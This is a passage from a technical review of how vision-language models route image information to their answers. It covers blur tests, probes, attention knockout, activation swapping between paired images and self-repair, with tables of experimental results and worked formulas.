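| Same answer at the strongest blur | 49.2% | 45.2% | 57.6% |
| Same answer at every level | 32.2% | 28.7% | 48.1% |
| Change in overall accuracy (points) | −22.8 | −28.4 | −12.4 |
| Accuracy of unchanged answers, compared with all answers on clear images (points) | +0.3 | +3.1 | +0.9 |

On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE benchmark, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct.

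The models may not have ignored the image in half of these questions, because a yes/no benchmark can produce the same pattern from a model that uses every clear photo. Suppose such a model is right about clear photos 93% of the time but answers "no" whenever a photo is blurred. If half of the correct answers are "no", about half of the model's answers will stay the same when the photos are blurred, about 93% of those unchanged answers will be correct, and its accuracy on blurred photos will be 50%. An unchanged answer shows that the model can give that answer without the missing detail, but not that it ignored the detail when the photo was clear.

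Zhou and colleagues also note that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence remains in the image. Their other tests suggest that many questions need little visual evidence. With no image, the three models scored 34–38% across the 42,078 questions, compared with 55–68% with clear images. When gray squares covered increasing amounts of the picture, up to 75%, 48–65% of answers stayed the same at every level of coverage.

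HallusionBench provides some evidence that the blur test responds to real differences between questions. In both Qwen models, the accuracy of unchanged answers fell faster for questions that depend on the image than for questions where the image only adds to what the model may already know. But the benchmark results can't show that the unused detail was present in the activations, and only the counting experiments provide evidence of that.

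### Details with and without names

Shahgir and colleagues propose that VLMs may fail to use visual information when they cannot name what it shows. They showed VLMs a marked point in one photo and asked which of four points in another photo matched it. Some points were on parts with common names, such as a bicycle pedal, and others on parts without them, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. They ran similar tests comparing common shapes with random squiggles, and celebrities' faces with unknown ones.

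To check what the activations contained, the researchers compared the vectors for the marked region with those for each option and chose the most similar option. This method uses no trained classifier, so it can't learn the matching task from labels. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, and guessing would score 25%.

| What the model has to match | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Similarity of activations, best layer |
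|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The gap between matching from the activations and the model's better answer was larger for things without names in nearly every model and task. Written reasoning made squiggles harder for the 8B model to match, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions of them. But named things were also easier to match from the activations alone, so part of the difference may not be due to names.

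A training experiment gives better evidence. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles. The training used single images with at most two shapes and included no matching questions. The model's accuracy at matching squiggles rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with people's names, and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma 3 4B also improved, though random strings helped it most. Names clearly can help, though some of the gain may come from seeing the squiggles during training.

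They aren't necessary, though. When Shahgir and colleagues trained the 2B model directly on matching, it scored 98.7% on new squiggles and did well on mazes, which it hadn't seen in training. It was more accurate than the model that had learned ordinary names, but its image tokens were less distinct under the logit lens. Someone relying on the lens could easily underestimate how much visual detail this model uses.

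### When the information isn't there

A model can also fail because it never forms the representation it needs. Singh and colleagues gave VLMs program code that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each shape the code would draw. Counting the shapes is easy in the finished picture but hard from the code, which lists the line coordinates in shuffled order. Given only the code, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did about as badly as the text-only models they were built from.

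The probes suggest that the visual representations are mostly missing, although the paper's subtitle describes this as a failure to use them. Linear probes predicted the number of shapes about equally well from the VLMs and the text-only models. A second test, which matched the models' activations on the code to an image encoder's features for the finished picture, also found no consistent advantage for the VLMs. Both kinds of model had some visual structure, but training on images hadn't added to it.

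Singh and colleagues then trained a 7B model to produce, when given the code, the activations it would have if given the picture. They did not instruct it to count shapes, but it got better at counting them from code, even in drawings with more shapes than any in its training data. This suggests that the missing structure matters, although the gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

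Sometimes one part of the system contains the information, but the next part can't interpret it. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B without any image-text pairs for certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. Its image encoder and its language model could each already represent these concepts. The combined model named them in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when training included the pairs. A probe on the encoder might therefore detect "umbrella" easily, even though the language model had never learned to connect that pattern to the concept. The paper did not test whether aligning the two kinds of representation would fix existing failures.

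### Dividing the information between image and question

Probes and the lens read one position at a time. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, instead asked how information about the answer is divided between the image tokens and the question tokens at each layer. For image activations $X_V$, question activations $X_L$ and a target $Y$, they split the total information into four parts:

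$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.$$

$R$ is the information that either source provides on its own, $U_V$ is available only from the image tokens, and $U_L$ only from the question tokens. $S$, called synergy, is available only from both together. For example, if $Y$ is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match, neither flip alone gives any information about $Y$, but the two together determine it.

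LLaVA's activations have too many dimensions to calculate these quantities directly. Wu and colleagues averaged the vectors over all image positions and over all question positions, reduced their dimensions, and transformed them to roughly follow a normal distribution. They could then estimate the four parts with a formula.

Across six types of question about everyday photos, $U_V$ was highest in the first layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and then declined. $U_L$ rose sharply from around layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total by the last layer. LLaVA-1.6-7B showed nearly the same pattern. The abstract reports synergy of less than 2%, but in the paper's detailed results it ranges from about 2.5% to 11%, depending on the type of question.

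The absolute values are doubtful as well. The totals for LLaVA-1.5 range from about 14 to 32 bits, but a choice among a million equally likely answers involves only about 20 bits. The totals therefore can't be literal amounts of information if $Y$ is the correct answer to the question, as the main text says, though an appendix describes $Y$ as the answer's logit. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and put more trust in the overall pattern.

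Even a perfect estimate would show only how well the activations predict $Y$, not whether the model's answer depends on them. "Unique to language" is also easy to misread, because it refers to where the information is, not where it came from. By the late layers, the question tokens may have absorbed a lot from the image, and Wu and colleagues interpret the rise in $U_L$ as visual information turning into language.

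To test this causally, they blocked all attention from the question tokens to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and recalculated the four parts. They predicted that $U_V$, synergy and the total would all increase, which happened for two of the six question types. For questions about relations between objects, for example, $U_V$ rose by 18%, synergy by 26% and the total by 8.6%. For three other types, the total fell slightly.

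The same experiment raises a problem for their interpretation. With that attention blocked in every layer, the question tokens can't get information directly from the image. If $U_L$ had been mostly visual information, it should have fallen sharply, but it rose for three types of question and fell by no more than about 3% for the others. Unless visual information reached the question tokens through other tokens between the image and the question, most of $U_L$ must come from the question's wording or from the estimation method.

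The intervention also does not show whether the model needs the connection to produce its answers, because it measured how the block changed the information in the activations, not how it changed the answers.

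## Tracing routes by blocking attention

A researcher can test whether LLaVA needs a connection to answer "Seattle" by blocking that connection and checking the answer, but this takes a separate run for every connection and every group of layers. It helps to first identify likely candidates from attention contributions, which all come from a single ordinary run.

### What attention contributions show

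The attention contribution from position $j$ to position $i$ is $j$'s term in the attention sum, added up over the heads:

$$a_{i \leftarrow j}^{(l)} = \sum_k A_{ij}^{(l,k)} \, W_O^{(l,k)} W_V^{(l,k)} \, h_j^{(l-1)}.$$

It is a vector, so comparing positions means reducing it to a number, such as its length.

Basu and colleagues used them to follow information into and out of the last token of phrases like "this building". The largest contributions from the image came in LLaVA's first attention layer, mostly from about the last 36 of the 576 image tokens. The contributions from "building" to the last position were largest much later, in layers 16–17. Basu and colleagues found this counter-intuitive. Their causal tracing had pointed to layers 1–4, so they expected the layers immediately after those to pass the result on.

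They suggest that the late image tokens may summarise the information relevant to the question. This can't be quite right in LLaVA, because its image tokens can't attend to the question. The first attention layer also receives the image vectors straight from the projector, so any summary it uses would have to come from the image encoder. Neo and colleagues tested the idea by blocking attention from the last row of image tokens to the other rows in the backbone. This did not change performance on their 100 questions about objects, whichever layers they blocked. The backbone evidently doesn't need to build a summary in that row, but the encoder may already have built one. A simpler possibility is that these tokens contribute a lot because they are the closest to the question in the sequence.

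The contributions in layers 16–17 were larger when LLaVA answered correctly, so Basu and colleagues tried using them to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76.

A large contribution does not necessarily change the answer. Another term in the sum may cancel it, later layers may not respond to it, the same information may arrive from elsewhere, or it may contain nothing useful. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied attention weights in Chameleon, a model trained from scratch on images and text together, using 10,000 photos of animals, each followed by "This animal is a". In the middle and final layers, the last image token received 66–86% of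 the attention from the text to the image. Yet photos with similar vectors at that token rarely showed the same kind of animal, so the token seems to hold almost no information about what the photo shows.

### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout tests directly whether the answer depends on a connection. To check whether LLaVA's question tokens need to read the photo of the Space Needle, a researcher would take these steps:

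1. Run the intact model and record the probability of its answer, $p_1$.
2. Choose the source positions $S$ (here the image tokens) and the target positions $T$ (here the question tokens).
3. Choose a window of neighbouring layers. In every attention head in those layers, add a mask to the scores before the softmax:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

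4. Run the model again, record the probability of the same answer, $p_2$, and compute the relative change:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%.$$

5. Move the window up by one layer and repeat.

Here $i$ is the position that attends and $j$ is the position it attends to. (The formula printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper has the two sets the other way round. Anyone who copied it literally would block the image from attending to the question, which the causal mask does already, and would see no effect.)

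An invented example with one head in one layer shows what the mask does. Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.2 to the image tokens, 0.3 to the question tokens and 0.5 to a marker at the start of the sequence. Per unit of weight, the image adds 2 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and its only rival, the question adds 1, and the marker adds nothing. The head then adds

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

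If the rest of the model adds 1.0, the total is 1.7 and the probability of "Seattle" is 0.846. Blocking the image removes its weight, and the softmax scales the other two up to 0.375 and 0.625. The head now adds 0.375, the total falls to 1.375, and the probability falls to 0.798, a relative change of −5.6%.

The image contributed 0.4, but blocking it cost only 0.325, because the question tokens gained weight. In general, if the source has weight $w$ and supplies $v$, and the remaining positions supply $r$ on average after rescaling, the head's output changes by

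$$\Delta a = -w\,(v - r).$$

Blocking therefore measures how much the source differs from what replaces it. If the other positions supply the same thing, so that $v = r$, blocking has no effect in that layer, even if the source's contribution was large.

### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang and colleagues applied knockout to four LLaVA models and gave the fullest results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photos. Three types offer a choice, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The others ask what two objects have in common, whether certain objects are present, or where something is in the picture. Each type had 570–1,000 questions, and they analyzed each model only on those it answered correctly. The window was nine layers wide.

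| Connection blocked | Layers with the largest effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0–4 | About −60%, averaged over all six types |
| Image to question | Around 10 | About −21%, averaged over four types; less for comparisons and questions about presence |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% for choosing an attribute; clear drops for the other types too |
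| Image to last position | None for most types | Little change, except a slight drop for questions about where something is |
| Last position to itself | None | Negligible |

This pattern suggests that LLaVA mainly uses the text-mediated route. Visual information enters the question tokens in the lower layers, then moves from them to the last position in the middle layers. Logit lens results are consistent with this timing. At the last position, the probability of the correct answer rose from almost zero to 20–70% around the middle of the model. The answer first appeared in lower case ("wood") and changed to "Wood" only in later layers, so tracking only the capitalised word would make the answer seem to emerge later than it did.

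The two drops for the image-to-question connection come mostly from different parts of the image. In the lower layers, blocking the patches outside the objects named in the question caused most of the drop. Around layer 10, blocking the patches on those objects had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first take in the image as a whole and then the relevant details. That is plausible, but the patches outside the objects will often far outnumber those on them, and blocking more tokens may simply disturb the early layers more.

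The 60% figure also comes from only one model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first drop was considerably smaller, although the stages came in the same order. The general pattern also held in two sets of questions that, like the one about the Space Needle, need outside knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LLaVA-1.6-13B with all the image tokens deleted from the last 20 layers. Accuracy stayed the same and inference took about 40% less time. This is good evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the image tokens in those layers, because deleting them blocks every route out of them at once.

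Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, found a similar route in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They gave the models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, with an instruction about which to use. Blocking attention from the instruction tokens to the picture moved the models towards the wrong source, while blocking it from the generated tokens made little difference.

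The route apparently runs through the words that specify which source to use, and their closeness to the answer doesn't seem to explain this result. The prompt also contained a format instruction, such as a request for a one-word answer, and blocking the picture from those tokens had little effect.

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) divided the text more finely in *From Vision to Language*. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos, each with two Italian descriptions, and tested whether the models preferred the correct one. In one example, a girl is upset because of a cockroach in one description and a loud noise in the other. They stopped one region of the text at a time from attending to the video, in all layers at once. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL, with 1,600 pairs of each kind.

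| Text blocked from the video | Spatial: answers changed | Spatial: accuracy (points) | Causal: answers changed | Causal: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | 8.2% | +0.1 | 4.7% | −0.8 |
| Option A | 17.6% | −5.0 | 14.6% | −7.9 |
| Option B | 15.0% | −2.6 | 10.9% | −4.9 |
| The user's whole message | 26.4% | −11.8 | 21.6% | −15.5 |
| Response | 8.4% | −0.4 | 4.4% | +0.3 |

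The answer options matter most, and the instruction matters little. This doesn't contradict the LLaVA results, because the instruction here only says to choose the correct description, while a GQA question names the objects and often the possible answers.

The row for the whole message is the most informative. Without any video, Qwen2.5-VL scored 54% on spatial pairs and 62% on causal ones, compared with 67% and 81% with it. Blocking the video from the user's message brought accuracy down to about 55% and 66%, which removes most of the benefit of having the video, even though the response tokens could still attend to it. (The models scored below 50% on pairs about the order of events even with the video, so those results are harder to interpret.)

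### When the last position reads the image directly

Neo and colleagues found more evidence for the direct route. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "What is on the bed?", started its answer with "It is a", and blocked the last position from attending to the tokens on the object and immediately around it. The model kept 82% of its performance when the block covered layers 15–24, and 67% when it covered all layers. They conclude that the last position extracts information about the object directly, in the middle to late layers.

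The conflict with the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B is smaller than it looks. Two-thirds of the performance remained under the complete block, so the direct route was often useful but usually not necessary. Only one of Zhang and colleagues' six question types showed some direct reading, and it asks for an object's location without listing possible answers, much as "What is on the bed?" lists no objects. Evidence for each answer can collect at the positions of words like "wood or metal", so the last position may have to get more from the image when a question doesn't list the answers.

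That can't be the whole explanation, because "What is common to the bike and the dog?" doesn't list answers either, and there was no clear direct reading for questions like it. The experiments also used different measures and blocked different layers. Patching between two intact images, which leaves the connections open, can help reconcile the results.

Longer answers give the model more opportunities to attend to the image. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photos, then stopped the generated tokens from attending to the image in every layer. Any visual information in the new descriptions had to come through the prompt. GPT-4 listed the objects in the original and new descriptions and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of objects in the new description that were also in the original with the share of the original objects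 that remained.

The average was 0.4. The practical maximum was about 0.8, because GPT-4 did not always list and match objects consistently. In one example, the model described a black cat in a sink but omitted the tap and the toothpaste. In another, it described a marine's white cap as black. The prompt tokens seem to hold the gist of a picture but not its details.

In a further test that supports this, Kaduri and colleagues kept the prompt tokens' activations from the "describe the image" run and used them to answer new yes/no questions, with or without a few of the image tokens. Guessing would score about 50%.

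| What the model could use | Scenes | Landmarks | Colours | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 83.5% | 90.4% | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Prompt tokens only | 73.5% | 64.9% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Prompt tokens and the 5% of image tokens with the most attention | 83.0% | 78.9% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The prompt tokens alone were fairly good for scenes but useless for colours and counting. Adding a small share of the image tokens restored most of what was missing. For landmarks such as the Space Needle, the prompt tokens alone did worse than for scenes but better than for colours and counting, although they might have held more information about the building if the prompt had been a question about it instead of "describe the image".

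The opposite block had a larger effect. When Kaduri and colleagues prevented the prompt tokens from attending to the image, the F1 score was zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to every image token. They take this to confirm that the prompt tokens hold an essential compressed version of the image. But the model repeated "I'm sorry" or replied that it had no access to visual content, rather than describing the image poorly. The prompt tokens may have lost only the information that there was a picture to describe, which would be enough to trigger a refusal, so this result can't show how much of a description has to pass through them.

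Kaduri and colleagues found that most of the transfer took place in the middle layers of both models they studied. When they allowed attention to the image only in layers 20–40 of InternVL2, about a quarter of its layers, the model scored 0.75–0.81, close to the intact model's scores. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4–20, about half of its layers.

### Tokens between the image and the question

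The possible routes described so far run through image tokens, question tokens and the last position. Real prompts also contain markers, and a single marker can carry most of the visual information.

In Chameleon and Emu3, a special token marks the end of the image. Serra and colleagues, who call this token a narrow gate, found that preventing the text from attending to it hurt image captions more than preventing the text from attending to all the image tokens. The token comes just after the image, so it can gather information from the whole image, which the text then gets by attending to the token. In Chameleon-7B, the token received 40–50% of the text's attention to the image in layers 2–6. Unlike the last image token, it also held information about the picture, since photos with similar vectors at this token often showed the same kind of animal.

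The four other models in the study didn't have this gate. In LLaVA-OneVision, for example, the information stayed spread across the image tokens. Chameleon and Emu3 are the only two trained from scratch on both images and text, and they can also generate images. Two of the other models, Janus and VILA-U, generate images too but started from a pretrained language model, so image generation alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a gate.

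A researcher who blocked only the image tokens in Chameleon would leave the gate open and could wrongly conclude that the text hardly depends on the image. Experiments on other models may have left similar routes open. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, the words "It is" came before the last position and could still attend to the object's tokens. In Kaduri and colleagues' experiment, the "query" had 60 tokens, far more than "describe the image" needs, so it presumably included other parts of the chat template.

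To avoid such gaps, we could assign every position after the image to a group and first block all the groups from attending to the image in every layer. The answers should then match those from a run in which the model receives no visual information. If they don't, visual information is still reaching the answer by some route.

### How the size of a drop can mislead

As in the toy model, a block can have too little effect because another route stays open. Information can also take the same route in other layers, since a target that can't attend to the image in layers 5–13 may do so in layer 14. This fits Neo and colleagues' results, in which blocking attention from the last position to the object's tokens and those immediately around it reduced performance by no more than 18% in any window of about ten layers, but by 33% when applied to all layers.

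Blocking attention can also do more than remove information, because the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. If the image tokens had 60% of a position's attention, blocking them multiplies all the other weights by 2.5. The position then receives a mixture that might never occur in ordinary use, and the answer may get worse because of that mixture rather than because the image information is missing. Blocking other tokens with a similar total weight is a useful control.

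Implementations also differ here. Serra and colleagues describe setting the attention weights to zero. If this happens after the softmax and the other weights aren't rescaled, the position receives less in total. In the worked example, the loss would be the full 0.4 instead of 0.325.

As in causal tracing, wide windows make effects larger but harder to locate. With a window of nine layers, the result for layer 4 comes from blocking attention in layers 0–8, and the result for layer 10 comes from blocking it in layers 6–14. The first of the two drops in LLaVA-1.5-13B could therefore arise anywhere in the first nine layers. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on one question type with windows of 1 to 15 layers. Both drops grew as the window widened, and they were separate in narrow windows but merged in wider ones. The percentages in the table apply only to a window of nine layers.

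As in the toy model, the choice of measure affects the results. The same drop in the logit difference lowers the probability less when the model is already confident, so some of the differences between question types may reflect differences in the model's confidence.

Accuracy has a different weakness, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Testa and colleagues blocked the video from the task instruction, Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer on 131 of the 1,600 spatial pairs, or about one in twelve, but accuracy rose by only 0.06 points. About 66 answers must have become right and 65 wrong.

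Probability can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the choice between answers. Suppose "Seattle" drops from 0.60 to 0.30 and "Portland" from 0.20 to 0.10, because the blocked model now often starts its answer with "The". The relative change for "Seattle" is −50%, yet the model prefers it to "Portland" as strongly as before. *Instruction Anchor* avoids this problem by rescaling the probabilities so that the competing answers, with up to ten wordings of each, add up to one. With $P$ for the rescaled probabilities before the block, $\tilde{P}$ for those after it, and $Y_p$ for the answer that follows the instruction, the score is

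$$\mathcal{I} = \mathrm{sign}\!\left[\tilde{P}(Y_p) - P(Y_p)\right] D_{KL}\!\left(P \,\|\, \tilde{P}\right).$$

The second factor, the KL divergence, measures how far the probabilities moved. The first factor is negative if the probabilities moved away from the right answer. In the example, the score is zero.

Finally, the choice of questions limits which changes a study can detect. Zhang and colleagues included only questions that the model answered correctly, so their experiments could not show whether blocking a connection can correct an error. Testa and colleagues also kept questions that the model answered incorrectly, so they could see that blocking a connection sometimes helps.

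## Tracing routes by swapping activations between two images

If blocking a connection doesn't change the model's answer, the model may not normally use that connection, or it may normally use it but still be able to answer without it. Interchange patching, which copies activations between runs on two intact photos, can help distinguish these cases because it leaves every connection open.

### How the swap works

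Suppose the original photo shows the Space Needle, the counterfactual photo shows the Eiffel Tower, and the question for both is "Which city is this building located in?" The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on both photos, check that it answers "Seattle" and "Paris", and save the activations from the Eiffel Tower run.
2. Run it on the Space Needle photo again. At one layer, overwrite the activations of all the image tokens with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run.
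3. Record the probability of "Paris".
4. Repeat this at every layer, then do the same for the question tokens and for the last position.

Salazar and colleagues measure the effect with a restoration score, which has the same form as the recovery formula in causal tracing. It compares the probability of the counterfactual answer ("Paris") in three runs: on the original photo ($P_{original}$), on the counterfactual photo ($P_{counterfactual}$), and on the original photo with the swap ($P_{swapped}$):

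$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{swapped} - P_{original}}{P_{counterfactual} - P_{original}}.$$

In an invented example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02 for the Space Needle photo, 0.90 for the Eiffel Tower photo, and 0.68 after the swap. The score is (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75, so the swap produced three-quarters of the change that switching photos would have. Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

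In a model like LLaVA, replacing all the image tokens before the first layer is the same as showing the model the other photo, so the score is 1 for either route. Replacing the last position's vector after the final layer also gives 1. The layers in between show which route the model uses. If it uses the text-mediated route, swapping the image tokens stops working at some middle layer, and swapping the question tokens starts working at about the same depth. If it uses the direct route, swapping the question tokens never works, and swapping the image tokens works until the image information has reached the last position.

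The choice of photos matters as much as the choice of tokens, because swapping activations can reveal only information that differs between the two runs. The same limit applies to changing the wording in causal tracing. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

### Two routes in one model

Salazar and colleagues tested three tasks, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B: identifying an object (recognition), locating one object relative to another (relations), and locating an object in the picture (localisation). Each task had a synthetic version, with one or two coloured shapes on a white background, and a version with natural images, mostly photographs.

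The two images in each synthetic pair differ in one feature. In a recognition pair, for example, a circle becomes a square of the same colour in the same place. For relations and localisation in the natural images, the counterfactual is the mirror image, so the correct answer switches between "left" and "right". The natural recognition pairs are different photos that share a question, such as "What is the person holding?"

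The first experiment swapped the question tokens' activations at all layers at once. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question tokens the other, and the table shows which of the two the model's output matched.

| Task | Images | Pairs | Follows the image tokens | Follows the question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
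| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localisation | Natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

The layer-by-layer swaps gave results consistent with this. For recognition, swapping the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers and then to the last position. Swapping three neighbouring layers at a time gave the same pattern, and so did the all-layer swap in the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL.

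Localisation is surprising because the route differs between shapes and photos even though the question is the same. Salazar and colleagues suggest that because a photo contains other objects, the model may first have to find the one in the question. This is plausible and would be easy to test by adding a few distracting shapes to the synthetic images. But it can't be a general rule for VLMs, since LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated route for localisation even with a single shape.

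Listing the possible answers in the prompt can also change the route. With a list ("Answer only with…"), swapping the question tokens began to change Qwen3-VL's answers to recognition questions, with large effects in several layers. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the list, so difficulty doesn't explain the change. Other rewordings, such as "Identify the shape of the object in the image", did not change the route. Listing the answers did not change the main route for relations or localisation.

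This fits the idea that evidence collects at the words for the possible answers, but the experiment can't confirm it. The swap covers the whole question, including the listed answers, so it doesn't show which words carry the object's identity.

### Blocking the same routes

Salazar and colleagues then blocked attention in all layers of the same model at once. They also gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the question tokens' activations at all layers with those from a run on the real image. The table's three middle columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

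| Task and images | Route according to the swaps | Image to last position blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last position blocked | Accuracy with a noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Recognition, natural | Direct | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9% |
| Relations, synthetic | Text-mediated | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Relations, natural | Text-mediated | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9% |
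| Localisation, synthetic | Direct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Localisation, natural | Text-mediated | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8% |

The recognition results show most clearly why one experiment isn't enough. The swaps indicate that the model uses the direct route, but blocking that route doesn't reduce accuracy, so the route isn't necessary. The question tokens alone are enough to produce the right answer when the picture is noise, even though they don't affect the answer when the picture contradicts them.

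For natural relations, the results of swapping and blocking are more consistent. Blocking the image from the question tokens cut accuracy from 85.1% to about 50%. The model scored 26.4% without an image, so about two-fifths of the accuracy gained from seeing the image remained after the block. The visual information behind that remaining gain must have reached the answer without passing through the question tokens.

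The last of the three blocks is harder to explain. If the last position reads the relation from the question tokens, cutting it off from them should lower accuracy a lot, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the visual information may have passed through the special tokens in the prompt, which they did not block, or that the model may have switched to the direct route.

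The direct route can't be the whole explanation, because the last position also needs information about the question. The image tokens can't supply this because they come before the question. Some of the special tokens after the question must therefore have passed on the content of the question, and they could easily have passed on visual information as well.

This affects the other results too. Salazar and colleagues never swapped the special tokens, so their "direct" route includes any information that bypasses the question tokens, even if it passes from the image to the last position through a chat marker. Blocking the last position from attending to the image leaves this indirect path open. Blocking both the last position and the question tokens from attending to the image at the same time would show how much visual information takes this path.

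The swaps and blocks also use different questions. For natural relations and localisation, the swaps use only left/right questions that the model answers correctly for both the original photo and its mirror image. The blocks use the full set, on which the model's accuracy for localisation was only 55.7%. This difference could explain part of any disagreement between the two tests on photos.

### How much the noise test shows

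The noise test shows that the question tokens hold enough visual information to produce the right answer, but the scoring is lenient. Unless the prompt lists the answers, Salazar and colleagues count an answer as right if the correct option scores highest among the valid options, even if the model would have written something else.

For synthetic localisation, accuracy was 100% and the restoration score was 0.08. The model's own first choice was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which was not an option. Among the four valid positions, the right one always ranked first. The question tokens therefore held the position, but the model would not have given it as its answer. (Even with the real image, its first choice was "center" in 184 cases.)

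Natural recognition also varied with the type of corruption, reaching 81.9% with noise and 91.7% with a plain black or white image. Noise may still contain patterns that the model treats as weak evidence for some object, so the lower figure probably understates how much information the question tokens hold.

LLaVA-1.5-7B complicates the division between routes. According to Salazar and colleagues, its swaps show the same overall pattern as Qwen3-VL's except for localisation, so its recognition should also use the direct route. Yet blocking the image from the question tokens lowered its accuracy on synthetic recognition by 75.5 points, to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

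One possible explanation is that LLaVA's question tokens depend on image information that is the same in both photos, such as the presence of a shape. Swapping activations between two photos of shapes would not reveal this dependence, but blocking the connection would remove the information. The block may also disrupt LLaVA in some more general way. In either case, a route can be necessary for reasons unrelated to the information the experimenter is tracking.

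### Backup or redundancy?

Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on the text-mediated route when it loses the direct one. This has good precedents in text-only models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The right ending is "Mary", which a few attention heads normally copy to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled these heads, backup heads took over.

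In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements. They disabled one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the answer's logit. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so self-repair doesn't depend on training with disabled parts.

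Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If disabling a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the logit lowers it by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

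Perhaps 30% of this repair came from the final normalisation step rather than from another part of the model taking over. This step divides by the size of the whole vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rescaling attention weights during a knockout can have a similar side effect in VLMs.

Salazar and colleagues describe the rerouting in VLMs as almost complete, in contrast to the partial repair in text-only models. But they measured accuracy, while the text-only studies (McGrath and colleagues; Rushing and Nanda) measured logits. A model that recovers only 70% of a lost logit may still answer every question correctly. The comparison would be fairer if all three studies used logits.

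The model may also not switch routes at all. The question tokens in the noise test come from an ordinary run, so they hold the object's identity even when the model is undisturbed. Suppose the two routes add up, as in the toy model, but the direct route adds 8 to the logit difference and the text-mediated route adds 2. Swapping the question tokens then leaves a logit difference of 6 in favor of the object in the image, and the restoration score is about 0.002. Blocking the direct route instead leaves 2, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.88.

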